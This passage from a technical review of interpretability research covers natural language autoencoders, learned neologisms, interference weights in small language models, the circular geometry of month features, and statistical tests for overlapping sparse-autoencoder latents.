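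*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment close to this thought experiment. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one of them, they told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start descriptions false. Another Claude model then checked the claims in the resulting texts against the original passages.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
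|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that learned from false statements ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also made the ordinary version less accurate, though it did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every warm-start description, the verbaliser stopped writing it after fewer than 100 of about 780 training iterations. A sentence that never changes wastes space because it carries no information about the activation, but a false statement can be useful if it varies with the passage.

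Instead of a learned code, the explanation may simply be that a little accurate information accounts for most of the reconstruction, even when the rest of the text is wrong. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when it was supposed to make everything false. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each description, which deals with the final token, reached 0.67.

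Anthropic's larger autoencoder was much more accurate. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. But it explained only 61% of the variance, less than either version on Qwen, so variance explained is evidently a poor guide to accuracy when comparing different models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that shuffling the points in a text, paraphrasing it or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. This is good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the words rather than in a hidden pattern of wording. It doesn't show that the text is true, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false. When they deleted individual claims, losing a true one usually did more harm than losing a false one, but the difference was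 too noisy to identify which claims were false. Claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Those accuracy checks cover claims about the passage, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about what the model believes or intends matter most to an auditor, but they need indirect tests. In one test, Claude completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The text describing its activation at the line break before that line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in that text, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude changed its rhyme to fit the edit about half the time.

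In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected that its training data contained questions translated into English with their answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. Because this suspicion could easily have been wrong, finding the data supports the texts better than their plausibility did.

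### Teaching the model a new word

If existing words are too coarse, researchers can add one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a method for this when they argued for new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) extended it and tested it in depth in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only that word's embedding. For each concept they used 2,100 training examples. Each paired a question ending in a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer" with a reply that showed the concept. They trained one word on single-sentence replies and another on flattering ones.

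They then asked Gemma what the word meant, either by requesting synonyms or with a twelve-question questionnaire whose answers another model condensed into a longer definition. Gemma had never seen a definition in training. To test its answers, they replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or definition and measured the effect, a procedure they call plug-in evaluation. The score is

(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

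Gemma's ordinary replies averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A definition that cut Gemma's average to 22 sentences would therefore score about 50%.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
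| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Unlike a single existing word, a paragraph usually captured most of the new word's effect. So for these concepts, much of the trouble with one-word labels is that they are too short. The frequent use of "like" is an exception. English can state it in a few words, but Gemma couldn't report what it had learned.

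Some definitions predict a model's behaviour fairly well even though annotators who judged them by whether they made sense would reject them. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that the researchers took this for a failure until they tried it. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to a single sentence. It also cut the median reply of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The replies were terser in tone than those Gemma gave when asked outright for a single sentence. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

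Other odd synonyms probably reflect each new embedding's starting point as much as its training. Each embedding started as a copy of an existing word's, either "accurate" or "single". Gemma's synonyms for the word that meant short answers were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical", and those for the word that meant frequent use of "like" were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

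A high plug-in score also doesn't prove that a definition is right. The long definition for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the training examples. It included an instruction to reply with random words or characters, which produces wrong answers but isn't what the examples showed. The test measures only one effect of a definition, and definitions with different meanings can have the same effect.

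People already had words for most of these concepts. The most interesting exception is a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. When asked for such an answer, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in its prompt. The word had partly come to mean "short", since 63% of the answers were also short. But it still helped when the request also called for numbers, and only 4% of those answers were short. The concept has a brief, exact definition in English, but even someone who knew the definition probably couldn't sort answers by reading them.

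## Whether unreadable interference is noise or knowledge

Good descriptions of every unit wouldn't explain how the units work together. To learn that, researchers examine the virtual weights between units, many of which make no sense to a reader. In one small language model, the largest direct connection from the token "IN" to a possible next token promotes "utions", a lower-case ending that looks out of place after capital letters. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, ask about connections like this one, "Do we assume that the model knows something we don't?" The connection may reflect a pattern in the training text that nobody has noticed. Or it may mean nothing and exist only because the model squeezes thousands of tokens into a few hundred dimensions.

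People can't tell by intuition whether unreadable interference is noise or knowledge, because a meaningless connection and an unfamiliar piece of knowledge look the same to someone who understands neither. Annotators who rejected every unreadable connection would discard anything the model had learned that people hadn't, while accepting them all would fill their account of the model with meaningless connections.

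### Why overlapping features have overlapping weights

Suppose two layers each have 100 dimensions and represent 1,000 features. There are a million possible connections from features in the first layer to features in the second, but the matrix between the layers has only 10,000 entries. Training therefore can't set the connections independently, and strengthening one changes others.

In a note that Anthropic published in May 2023, Chris Olah worked out how. Write u for the directions of features in the first layer and v for those in the second, all of length 1. To connect feature A to feature B with strength s, training has to add the matrix s·v_B u_Aᵀ. This also creates a connection from any other feature C to any other feature D, with strength

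s × (u_A · u_C) × (v_B · v_D)

If A and C have a cosine of 0.3, and B and D have a cosine of 0.4, a useful connection of strength 10 from A to B also creates a connection of strength 1.2 from C to D.

These by-products are small individually, but they add up. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, so a connection of strength 1 typically creates a by-product of about 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, between two other features. If the matrix holds 10,000 useful connections and their by-products have random signs, the total for that pair is typically about √10,000 × 0.01, or 1. That is as large as a useful connection, so an annotator can't find the useful ones just by picking the largest.

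Olah also noted that overlapping weights sometimes seem to help each other, whereas overlap between features "always seems harmful". Later work has cast doubt on the claim about features.

### Two definitions of an interference weight

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, returned to the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of features x and then try to recover it:

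x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Researchers had used this model to study how features share space. Olah and colleagues treated the product U = WᵀW as a table of virtual weights, in which Uᵢⱼ connects input feature j to output feature i. Without compression, the best weights connect each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. Compression makes this impossible, and in the five-vector example it leaves unwanted connections of 0.309 and −0.809.

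One definition of interference is the difference between the model's weights and the ideal weights that training would find if it could set every connection between features directly. Under the other definition, a weight is interference if removing it alone does not make the model's predictions worse, as measured by the loss.

The definitions can conflict. Suppose a connection would ideally have a strength of 1 and compression has reduced it to 0.7. It contains interference of −0.3 by the first definition, but it is a real weight by the second because the model does worse without it. By the first definition, there can even be interference where there is no connection, if an uncompressed model would have learned one there.

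To see whether interference is an accident of training, Olah and colleagues trained a model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful weights, which reduced the loss, were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly and the interference weights still didn't. This suggests a test that needs no annotator, because a connection the model has learned from the data should reappear when it is retrained from a different starting point.

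The test fails if both models happen to arrange their features the same way, because their interference weights will then match too. Olah and colleagues had to choose the settings of a more realistic toy model carefully to avoid this. In that model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they seem to in language models.

Noise in this sense still affects what a model does. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, so someone studying how an attacker could mislead a model can't ignore them. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced.

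### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model represents 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in 256 dimensions. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents to reproduce the MLP's output, then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs (tokens and positions), latents and outputs.

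| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to latent, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Latent to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to latent, through four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
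| Input to input, deciding where the heads attend | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. One advantage of such a small model is that its input and output tokens need no interpretation, so if a connection between two tokens makes no sense, the cause can't be a badly chosen latent.

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. *Effectiveness* measures how far a weight moves the model's output, for better or worse. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Take a weight w from some source to an output token. Let s be the activity of the source and p the probability that the model gives to the output token. Effectiveness is the average over many tokens of

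½ (sw)² p(1 − p)

This approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight. Helpfulness is the average of

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

when the output token is the correct one, and of the same expression without the final sw when it isn't. Two invented connections show how the scores behave on a single token.

| | Connection to a likely token | Connection to an unlikely token |
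|---|---|---|
| Strength, sw | 2 | 4 |
| Probability, p | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| Effectiveness | 0.42 | 0.0008 |
| Change in loss on removal, if the token is correct | +1.70 | +4.00 |
| Change in loss on removal, if it is wrong | −0.30 | −0.0001 |

The second connection is twice as strong but about 500 times less effective, because its token remains very unlikely even with the extra support. The first connection does harm whenever its token is wrong, but at these values it helps on average if the token is correct more than 15% of the time.

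The connection from "IN" to "utions" resembles the second one. Turner and colleagues found that "utions" never follows "IN" in the model's training text, so only the last row applies, and that row is negative for every positive weight. The connection does slight harm each time "IN" occurs. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions".

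When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second. "E" follows "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, a word from the training text, and the other top tokens were also capital letters that could plausibly follow "IN". The annotator's intuition was right in this case, and the loss supports it without relying on intuition.

### Where intuition goes wrong

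Large weights aren't always misleading. A latent for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful.

A latent active mainly on line breaks in code is much harder to read. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the strongest negative weights come from blank-space tokens on which the latent is sometimes weakly active. An annotator might reasonably conclude that the latent tracks position and that the negative weights are noise.

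Both conclusions would be wrong. The latent also receives position information through attention, which almost cancels the direct weights and leaves a roughly constant amount. The negative weights are among the most helpful. The latent gets its main signal by attending to earlier code such as "public", and that signal is about as strong on other blank space as on line breaks. Because of the negative weights, the latent needs more signal to activate on other blank space, so it is mostly active on line breaks. The connection makes sense once someone has worked out the rest of the circuit, but an annotator who looked at the connection alone would have rejected a working part of the model.

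Effectiveness doesn't always separate useful weights from harmful ones either. Another latent responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the useful ones.

### How much of the model is interference

Turner and colleagues next removed weights in bulk, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text held out from training. They report the loss in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm.

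| Weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average. So more than two thirds of the connections hardly matter on ordinary text, whether or not anyone can read them. But the model did much worse with only 1% of the weights, which is roughly the number of parameters it started with.

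Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight is helpful or harmful, so Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights on a billion tokens. They found that 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and about 13% had no effect. On its own, this is weak evidence that nearly half the connections hold knowledge, because if the other 87% were equally likely to be helpful or harmful, about 43.5% of all weights would still have positive average helpfulness.

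The size of the effects is better evidence. The combined benefit of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times the combined harm of the harmful ones. Turner and colleagues also counted only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, and tens of percent were still helpful. They estimate that keeping 2.4% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the benefit. That is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

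### What the loss leaves open

A test based on loss can settle cases that an annotator can't, but it takes a lot of compute. Helpfulness is easy to calculate for weights that lead directly to an output, but calculating it for the rest is compute-intensive even in this tiny model. A dictionary with 10 million latents has up to 100 trillion pairs to test. Olah and colleagues therefore used their toy models to try substitutes that need less compute, such as a weight's average effect or how often it has any effect. The results were promising when they gave more credit for finding the weights that matter most.

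Some weights that lower the loss may also contain little knowledge. Suppose that one path raises the score of "utions" by 4 and another lowers it by 4. Removing only the second path would make "utions" about 55 times more likely relative to other tokens, so its weight counts as helpful. Removing both would change nothing. The second weight is useful only because it corrects an accident elsewhere in the model, so a weight can be helpful without containing knowledge about language.

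The score also depends on the text, so a weight that encodes a rare fact would be very hard to tell from an accident. A weight that improved the prediction by 1 nat, but on only one token in a billion, would have an average helpfulness of 10⁻⁹. Turner and colleagues calculate that the whole model improves on uniform guessing by 4.94 nats per token, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each virtual weight. The rare weight would have only a fifteenth of that average, and a random sample of a billion tokens would have a 37% chance of missing the one token where it matters.

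Turner and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty lies in the choice of units. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word are followed by tokens that begin a new one. A single connection between the two categories can express this rule. If each category contains 1,000 tokens, expressing the rule between individual tokens takes a million connections, most of which would look arbitrary on their own. These connections would be fragments of a familiar rule, and the remedy would be to find better units.

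Some researchers instead try to prevent interference weights from forming. The LessWrong post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a method in which two latents are either connected or not, with no weak connections left to interpret. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication of a related method, which trains the language model itself with mostly zero weights. The replication's circuits were small and readable but could misrepresent what the model was computing.

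### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that overlap between features, treated so far as a drawback, can also be useful when the features tend to occur together. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained the same toy model as before to compress and recover the lists. The words took the place of the independent features used earlier.

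The derivation is simplest without the ReLU, and with each word's presence xᵢ measured relative to its average so that the bias disappears. If wᵢ is the direction of word i, the network's estimate of xᵢ is

x̂ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Iᵢ, where Iᵢ = Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all the other words j

The first term is the word's own signal and Iᵢ is the interference. Writing eᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ for the error and rearranging gives

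Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ − eᵢ

Suppose the words are so strongly correlated that the lists fit into the available dimensions without loss. The best network then has no error, and the interference is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the signal that the word's own direction doesn't supply.

For example, suppose that "December" and "Christmas" always appear together and share a single dimension. Each can have a direction of length 1/√2. When both words are present, the estimate for "Christmas" gets ½ from the word itself and ½ from "December", which adds up to the correct value of 1. Without the interference, the estimate would be half the correct value. The arrangement fails if "Christmas" ever appears alone, because the network's estimate will then be ½ for both words.

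Sharing dimensions in this way also allows smaller weights. If the network relies on a ReLU to filter out interference, each word needs a direction of length about 1, so the squared lengths of 10,000 directions add up to about 10,000. If it instead uses the correlations to fit the words into 1,000 dimensions, the total is only 1,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is often used in training, favours the second solution.

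Real words don't always occur together, so the network that Prieto and colleagues trained combined both methods. Given only "Christmas", it estimated 0.2 instead of 1. In real passages containing "Christmas", words such as "December" and "Day" usually raised the estimate closer to 1, and interference improved the estimate in 81% of cases. When those words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias mostly prevented false positives.

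The link from "December" to "Christmas" is easy to understand, but the same mechanism produces links that are harder to read. The estimate for "mbar" improved in every passage that contained it, with help from terms such as "inHg". An annotator who didn't know that these are units of air pressure (millibars and inches of mercury) might well dismiss the connection as noise.

The two definitions of interference probably classify the connection between "December" and "Christmas" differently. An uncompressed network would copy each word, so the ideal weight between them is zero and the whole connection is interference under the first definition. Under the second, the connection is probably real, because removing such a connection usually makes the estimate worse. Turner and colleagues use the second definition, so helpful overlap doesn't contradict their results. But since overlap can help, a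 researcher can't call a connection noise merely because it would disappear in a larger model.

Even with helpful overlap, most words still needed filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well without a ReLU, but another 4,073 words needed one.

### The circle of months

Compression can also arrange related words in recognisable shapes, the best known being a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calculations like finding the month five months after November, so these are real representations if the standard is whether the model uses them.

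Prieto and colleagues found the months in a circle in their network too, although it never had to calculate a date. The explanation is that January appears with February and December more often than with August. Suppose that the correlation between two months depends only on the number of months d between them, and call it C(d). Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month j the coordinate cos(2πj/12). Multiplying these coordinates by the table of correlations gives, for month i,

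Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(2πd/12)

Only the pattern's scale changes, so it is a principal component of the data, one of the independent patterns of variation. The coordinates sin(2πj/12) form another with the same λ. A network with limited space keeps the components with the largest λ. These two are among them if nearby months are more strongly correlated than distant ones. Plotting one against the other puts the months on a circle in calendar order.

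The direction for "Christmas" lies on December's side of the circle, so "December" raises the estimate for "Christmas" and months on the opposite side lower it. Because twelve evenly spaced directions around a circle add up to zero, these effects nearly cancel when a passage mentions every month, and the network doesn't falsely detect "Christmas".

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived the same circle from the statistics of English and found that it closely matched the arrangement in large language models. They then removed every pairing of two months from their table of word pairs in Wikipedia. Word embeddings built from the remaining pairs still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

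Other seasonal words explain this. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The table covers 25,000 words, so it has 625 million entries, of which the experiment removed only 144. The overlap between "March" and "April" thus reflects how each word relates to many others, and an annotator who examined only the connection between those two words would miss most of the evidence for the overlap.

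If the statistics of the training text determine which features overlap, some by-products of that overlap should reappear in every training run, even where they don't improve the model's predictions. When two runs are compared, disagreement is therefore better evidence of noise than agreement is of useful knowledge.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls overlap *structural* when it reflects relations in the data, as with the days of the week, and *incidental* when the model has merely packed together features that rarely occur at the same time, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. A regular shape doesn't show which kind of overlap is present. The paper proves that limited space forces features in toy models into regular arrangements, and the five features in Elhage and colleagues' pentagon were unrelated.

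The order of the months sets them apart. Ignoring rotations and reflections, twelve items can be arranged around a circle in about 20 million ways, and the models put the months in calendar order. People could recognise this because they already knew the calendar. If a model put twelve items in an order that nobody had a name for, an annotator would have no reason to think it more meaningful than the pentagon. A researcher could still check whether neighbours on the circle tend to occur together in the training text.

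That check would miss circles with a different origin. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 on data in which no two numbers were correlated, and circles appeared anyway because the network calculated with sines and cosines. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the sines and cosines in each number's embedding, and to 3% when they removed only those values.

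A readable arrangement also doesn't guarantee that the network represents each item well. Words that the Wikipedia network recovered poorly still clustered by subject. An annotator who found a rare medical term among other medical terms might conclude that the network represented it well, even though the network could barely distinguish it from them.

### Connections that remain undecided

Turner and colleagues compared effectiveness with helpfulness for 1,111 weights, chosen to include many of the most effective. The most effective weights were helpful, and within each type of connection they were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. Weights with very little effectiveness had almost no effect on the loss. Between these extremes, effectiveness did not distinguish helpful weights from harmful ones. More data can show whether some of these weights help or hurt overall, but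 a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the answer may change with the text.

Other weights clearly lower the model's loss, but nobody can explain why. Such a weight could be a fragment of a familiar rule, a correction for interference elsewhere, or an association that people haven't noticed, and measuring the loss doesn't reveal which. Examining the passages where removing the weight harms predictions most might narrow this down.

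Researchers often can't do even that in large models. Turner and colleagues recall that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connected latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. Anthropic had suggested, without further evidence, that these were interference weights. They had no effect on the sampled text, but a weight could have an effect if an unusual prompt activated both of the latents it connects.

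Strong overlap between features whose meanings seem unrelated is just as hard to classify. The model may have packed them together because they rarely occur in the same text, or they may occur together for a reason nobody has found.

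## Turning an unexpected regularity into a hypothesis about stored knowledge

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) searched two small language models for latents whose directions overlap although their descriptions have little in common. One such pair links the name "Beethoven" to words for frustration or annoyance. Two other language models examined the pair and found no connection. Gong and colleagues then suggested that, because Beethoven went deaf, text about him may often mention suffering. If they are right, an overlap that looked like noise was evidence of something the models had learned. But the overlap could also come from chance, spelling or the SAE, and a plausible explanation doesn't rule those out.

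### Overlapping latents with unrelated descriptions

Gong and colleagues used public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, with 32,768 latents in each dictionary. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions, and an embedding model turned each one into a list of numbers, so that the similarity of two descriptions was a cosine too. A pair of latents had to meet three conditions:

- The cosine between the latents' directions was above 0.4.
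- The similarity between their descriptions was below 0.2.
- The other model had a matching pair, with a similarity above 0.5 between the descriptions of the two pairs.

This left 459,229 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini, not people, judged whether the latents in a pair were related, using the descriptions and the five passages that activated each latent most strongly. Under their instructions, even loose associations counted, such as the one between "boat" and "sand".

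| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 called the pair related | 10.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5-mini called the pair related | 28.7% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| Both gave the same answer | 80.3% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.22 | |

Agreement of about 80% sounds high, but two annotators who usually answer "unrelated" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

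κ = (observed agreement − accidental agreement) / (1 − accidental agreement)

If the two annotators had answered independently, each at the same rates as before, they would have agreed on 66.7% of the Pythia pairs, so κ is (0.803 − 0.667)/0.333, or 0.41. That is modest agreement, and a κ of 0.22 is poor.

In 27.7% of pairs, at least one annotator marked a relation, which implies that both did in 8.6%. GPT-5-mini therefore marked a relation in about nine in ten of the pairs where DeepSeek-V3 did, and in many others. The two differed mainly in how loose a connection they counted as a relation.

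Some of the connections they found were based only on spelling. One latent responds to playing cards, and its partner responds to authors of economic studies, including one named Card. Another responds to the letters "acher", and its partner responds to minimum-wage researchers, including one named Wascher.

On a slide for the 2026 ICLR conference, Gong and colleagues infer from the low recognition rate that many meaningful structures in language models "remain implicit and cannot be readily verbalized". This assumes that the unrecognised pairs are meaningful. If two latents overlap by accident, "unrelated" is the right answer. The annotators were also not the models that contained the pairs, so their answers don't show what a model can report about its own associations. And a bad description can make two closely related latents look unrelated.

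A matched comparison better measures how informative the overlap is. Gong and colleagues matched each of 3,800 strongly overlapping pairs with a pair from the same layer whose descriptions were about equally dissimilar but whose directions had a cosine below 0.1. GPT-5-mini was given the two pairs in random order and picked the overlapping one as more related 64.3% of the time. A judge who recognised a relation in 28.6% of the overlapping pairs and guessed on the rest would do equally well, since 0.286 + 0.714 × 0.5 = 0.643. Overlap is therefore some evidence of a relation, but GPT-5-mini was also given the passages, so shared spelling may account for part of the result.

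When a pair recurs in a second model, the strength of that evidence depends on how easy it is to find a match. Suppose that 50 latents in the second model have descriptions similar to the first latent's, and another 50 have descriptions similar to its partner's. That gives 2,500 candidate pairs. If one pair in a thousand overlaps strongly for some unrelated reason, there is a 92% chance of finding at least one match by accident. A researcher could measure how often accidental matches occur by shuffling the descriptions in the second model and counting the matches again. Even when a feature does recur, that doesn't show that its label is right, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

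The number of pairs can also overstate how many regularities need explaining. Gong and colleagues found overlap between locations and programming-language data types in more than two models. If 100 latents for locations each overlap with all 100 latents for data types, they make 10,000 pairs but only one regularity.

Gong and colleagues found that this kind of overlap affects what models write, so the overlap matters even if it has no meaning.

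### From a regularity to a test

To turn an odd pair like Beethoven and frustration into a hypothesis, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Record the regularity exactly, along with how many other candidates the search covered.
2. Compare it with a null model that lacks the supposed association but is otherwise as similar as possible.
3. List the rival causes: chance, shared tokens, co-occurrence in the training text, an artefact of the SAE, and a real association in the model.
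4. Find a prediction on which these causes disagree.
5. Test the prediction on new text and by intervening on the model.
6. Repeat the test on another model, preferably one with different training text.
7. If the hypothesis is about the world, check the world.

This requires a hypothesis clear enough to be proved wrong, even if the pair makes no sense to anyone at the start. Most of the work is in building the null model and checking rival causes.

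### How much overlap chance produces

The cosine between two random directions of length 1 in *n* dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√n. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's *n* coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square is 1/*n* on average. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.021.

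A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 pairs, or about 134 million. The largest of *N* roughly normal values lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. For 134 million pairs that is 6.1 standard deviations, or a cosine of 0.13, though a more exact calculation gives 0.12. The most overlapping pair in the dictionary should therefore have a cosine about six times the typical size, even if every direction is random.

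A cosine of 0.25 is 12 standard deviations from zero, and the expected number of such pairs is less than 10⁻²⁴ if directions are spread evenly through the space. It needs an explanation, but the explanation may have nothing to do with these two latents, because real directions aren't spread evenly.

If all the directions lie within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, for example, the standard deviation of their cosines rises to 1/√200, or 0.071. If every direction instead has a component of 0.4 along one common direction and is otherwise random, the cosines vary around 0.4², or 0.16.

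| How 16,384 random directions are spread | Average cosine | Standard deviation | Largest cosine | Pairs above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 2,304 dimensions | 0 | 0.021 | 0.12 | None |
| Evenly over 200 dimensions | 0 | 0.071 | 0.39 | About 23,000 |
| With a common component of 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.017 | 0.26 | About 17 |

In the last two rows, a researcher who used the first row as the null would report associations between unrelated latents.

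Measurements suggest that this danger is real. If directions were evenly spread over Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, at most 2.4% of pairs would have a cosine above 0.1. Gong and colleagues found 14.5% in one layer. Some of the excess must come from latents with related meanings, since a dictionary usually has many latents for similar things. Some may also come from the overall shape of the space.

A stricter null preserves the uneven spread of the real directions. The researcher draws artificial directions with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, scales them to length 1, and counts how many pairs exceed the threshold. If the real dictionary has 5,000 pairs above 0.4 and the artificial ones average 4,000, most of the overlapping pairs need no special explanation. This null is conservative because real associations between features also affect the covariance. A pair that stands out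 against it is a better candidate than one that stands out only against evenly spread directions.

To find out whether the SAE produced the overlap, the researcher needs another comparison, such as one with a dictionary that has partly frozen random values. Passing all these comparisons shows that the overlap needs explaining, but doesn't explain it.

### Three things "stored knowledge" can mean

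Researchers who say that a model has stored an association may mean that the association is a statistic of the training text. In Beethoven's case, words for frustration would be more common near his name than near other composers' names. Anyone can check this by counting words in that text, without examining the model's internals. Related features that often appear together may overlap for this reason, and the overlap can help the model reconstruct them.

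They may also mean that the model uses the association. In that case, the name "Beethoven" changes the model's later computation so that words for frustration become more likely, and removing the overlap weakens this effect. A model could fail to use a statistic in its training text. It could also use an association that the text doesn't support, because overlapping directions can create one by accident.

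Or they may mean that the association is true. Many texts connect Napoleon with being short, and a model trained on them would probably learn to use the connection. But Napoleon was about average height for his time, and experiments on the model alone could not reveal the mistake.

The claim about the world is easy to check for Beethoven, because he wrote of his despair at going deaf in a letter of 1802 and biographers have long known about it. So even if the hypothesis of Gong and colleagues is right, people would learn something about two language models and nothing about Beethoven. A true association that nobody had noticed would be a more valuable discovery, but the last check, whether the association is true of the world, would then be the hardest.

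### Telling the rival causes apart

Each rival cause of the Beethoven overlap makes a prediction that could fail.

| Cause | What a researcher should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Chance | The overlap is no larger than in the strict null, and it disappears when the model is retrained from a different random start |
| Shared tokens | The overlap depends on the spelling of the name, and passages about the composer that avoid the name don't show it |
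| SAE artefact | Directions computed straight from the model's activations don't overlap |
| Co-occurrence that the model doesn't use | Words for frustration are unusually common near the name, but removing the overlap leaves the model's predictions unchanged |
| An association that the model uses | Removing the overlap makes words for frustration less likely after "Beethoven" but has little effect after "Haydn" |

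The researcher can compute a direction without an SAE by averaging the model's activations over passages about Beethoven and subtracting the average over similar passages about Haydn. The subtraction removes most of what the two sets of passages have in common, such as being about a composer. The researcher can compute a direction for frustration the same way, using matched pairs of sentences.

Counting words takes the least work, so it makes sense to do it first, but it still needs a large enough sample. Suppose that 2% of passages about other composers contain a word for frustration, and 3% of passages about Beethoven do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher needs about 3,800 passages of each kind. With only 200 of each, the researcher would probably find no significant difference, whether or not the hypothesis was right.

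An association can reflect co-occurrence in the training text and also be used by the language model, because the model would learn it from that text. Only the intervention shows whether the model relies on the association, and it needs the usual controls, such as using values that occur naturally and comparing the result with that of another edit of the same size. A rise in the loss after the edit would suggest that the association also helps prediction.

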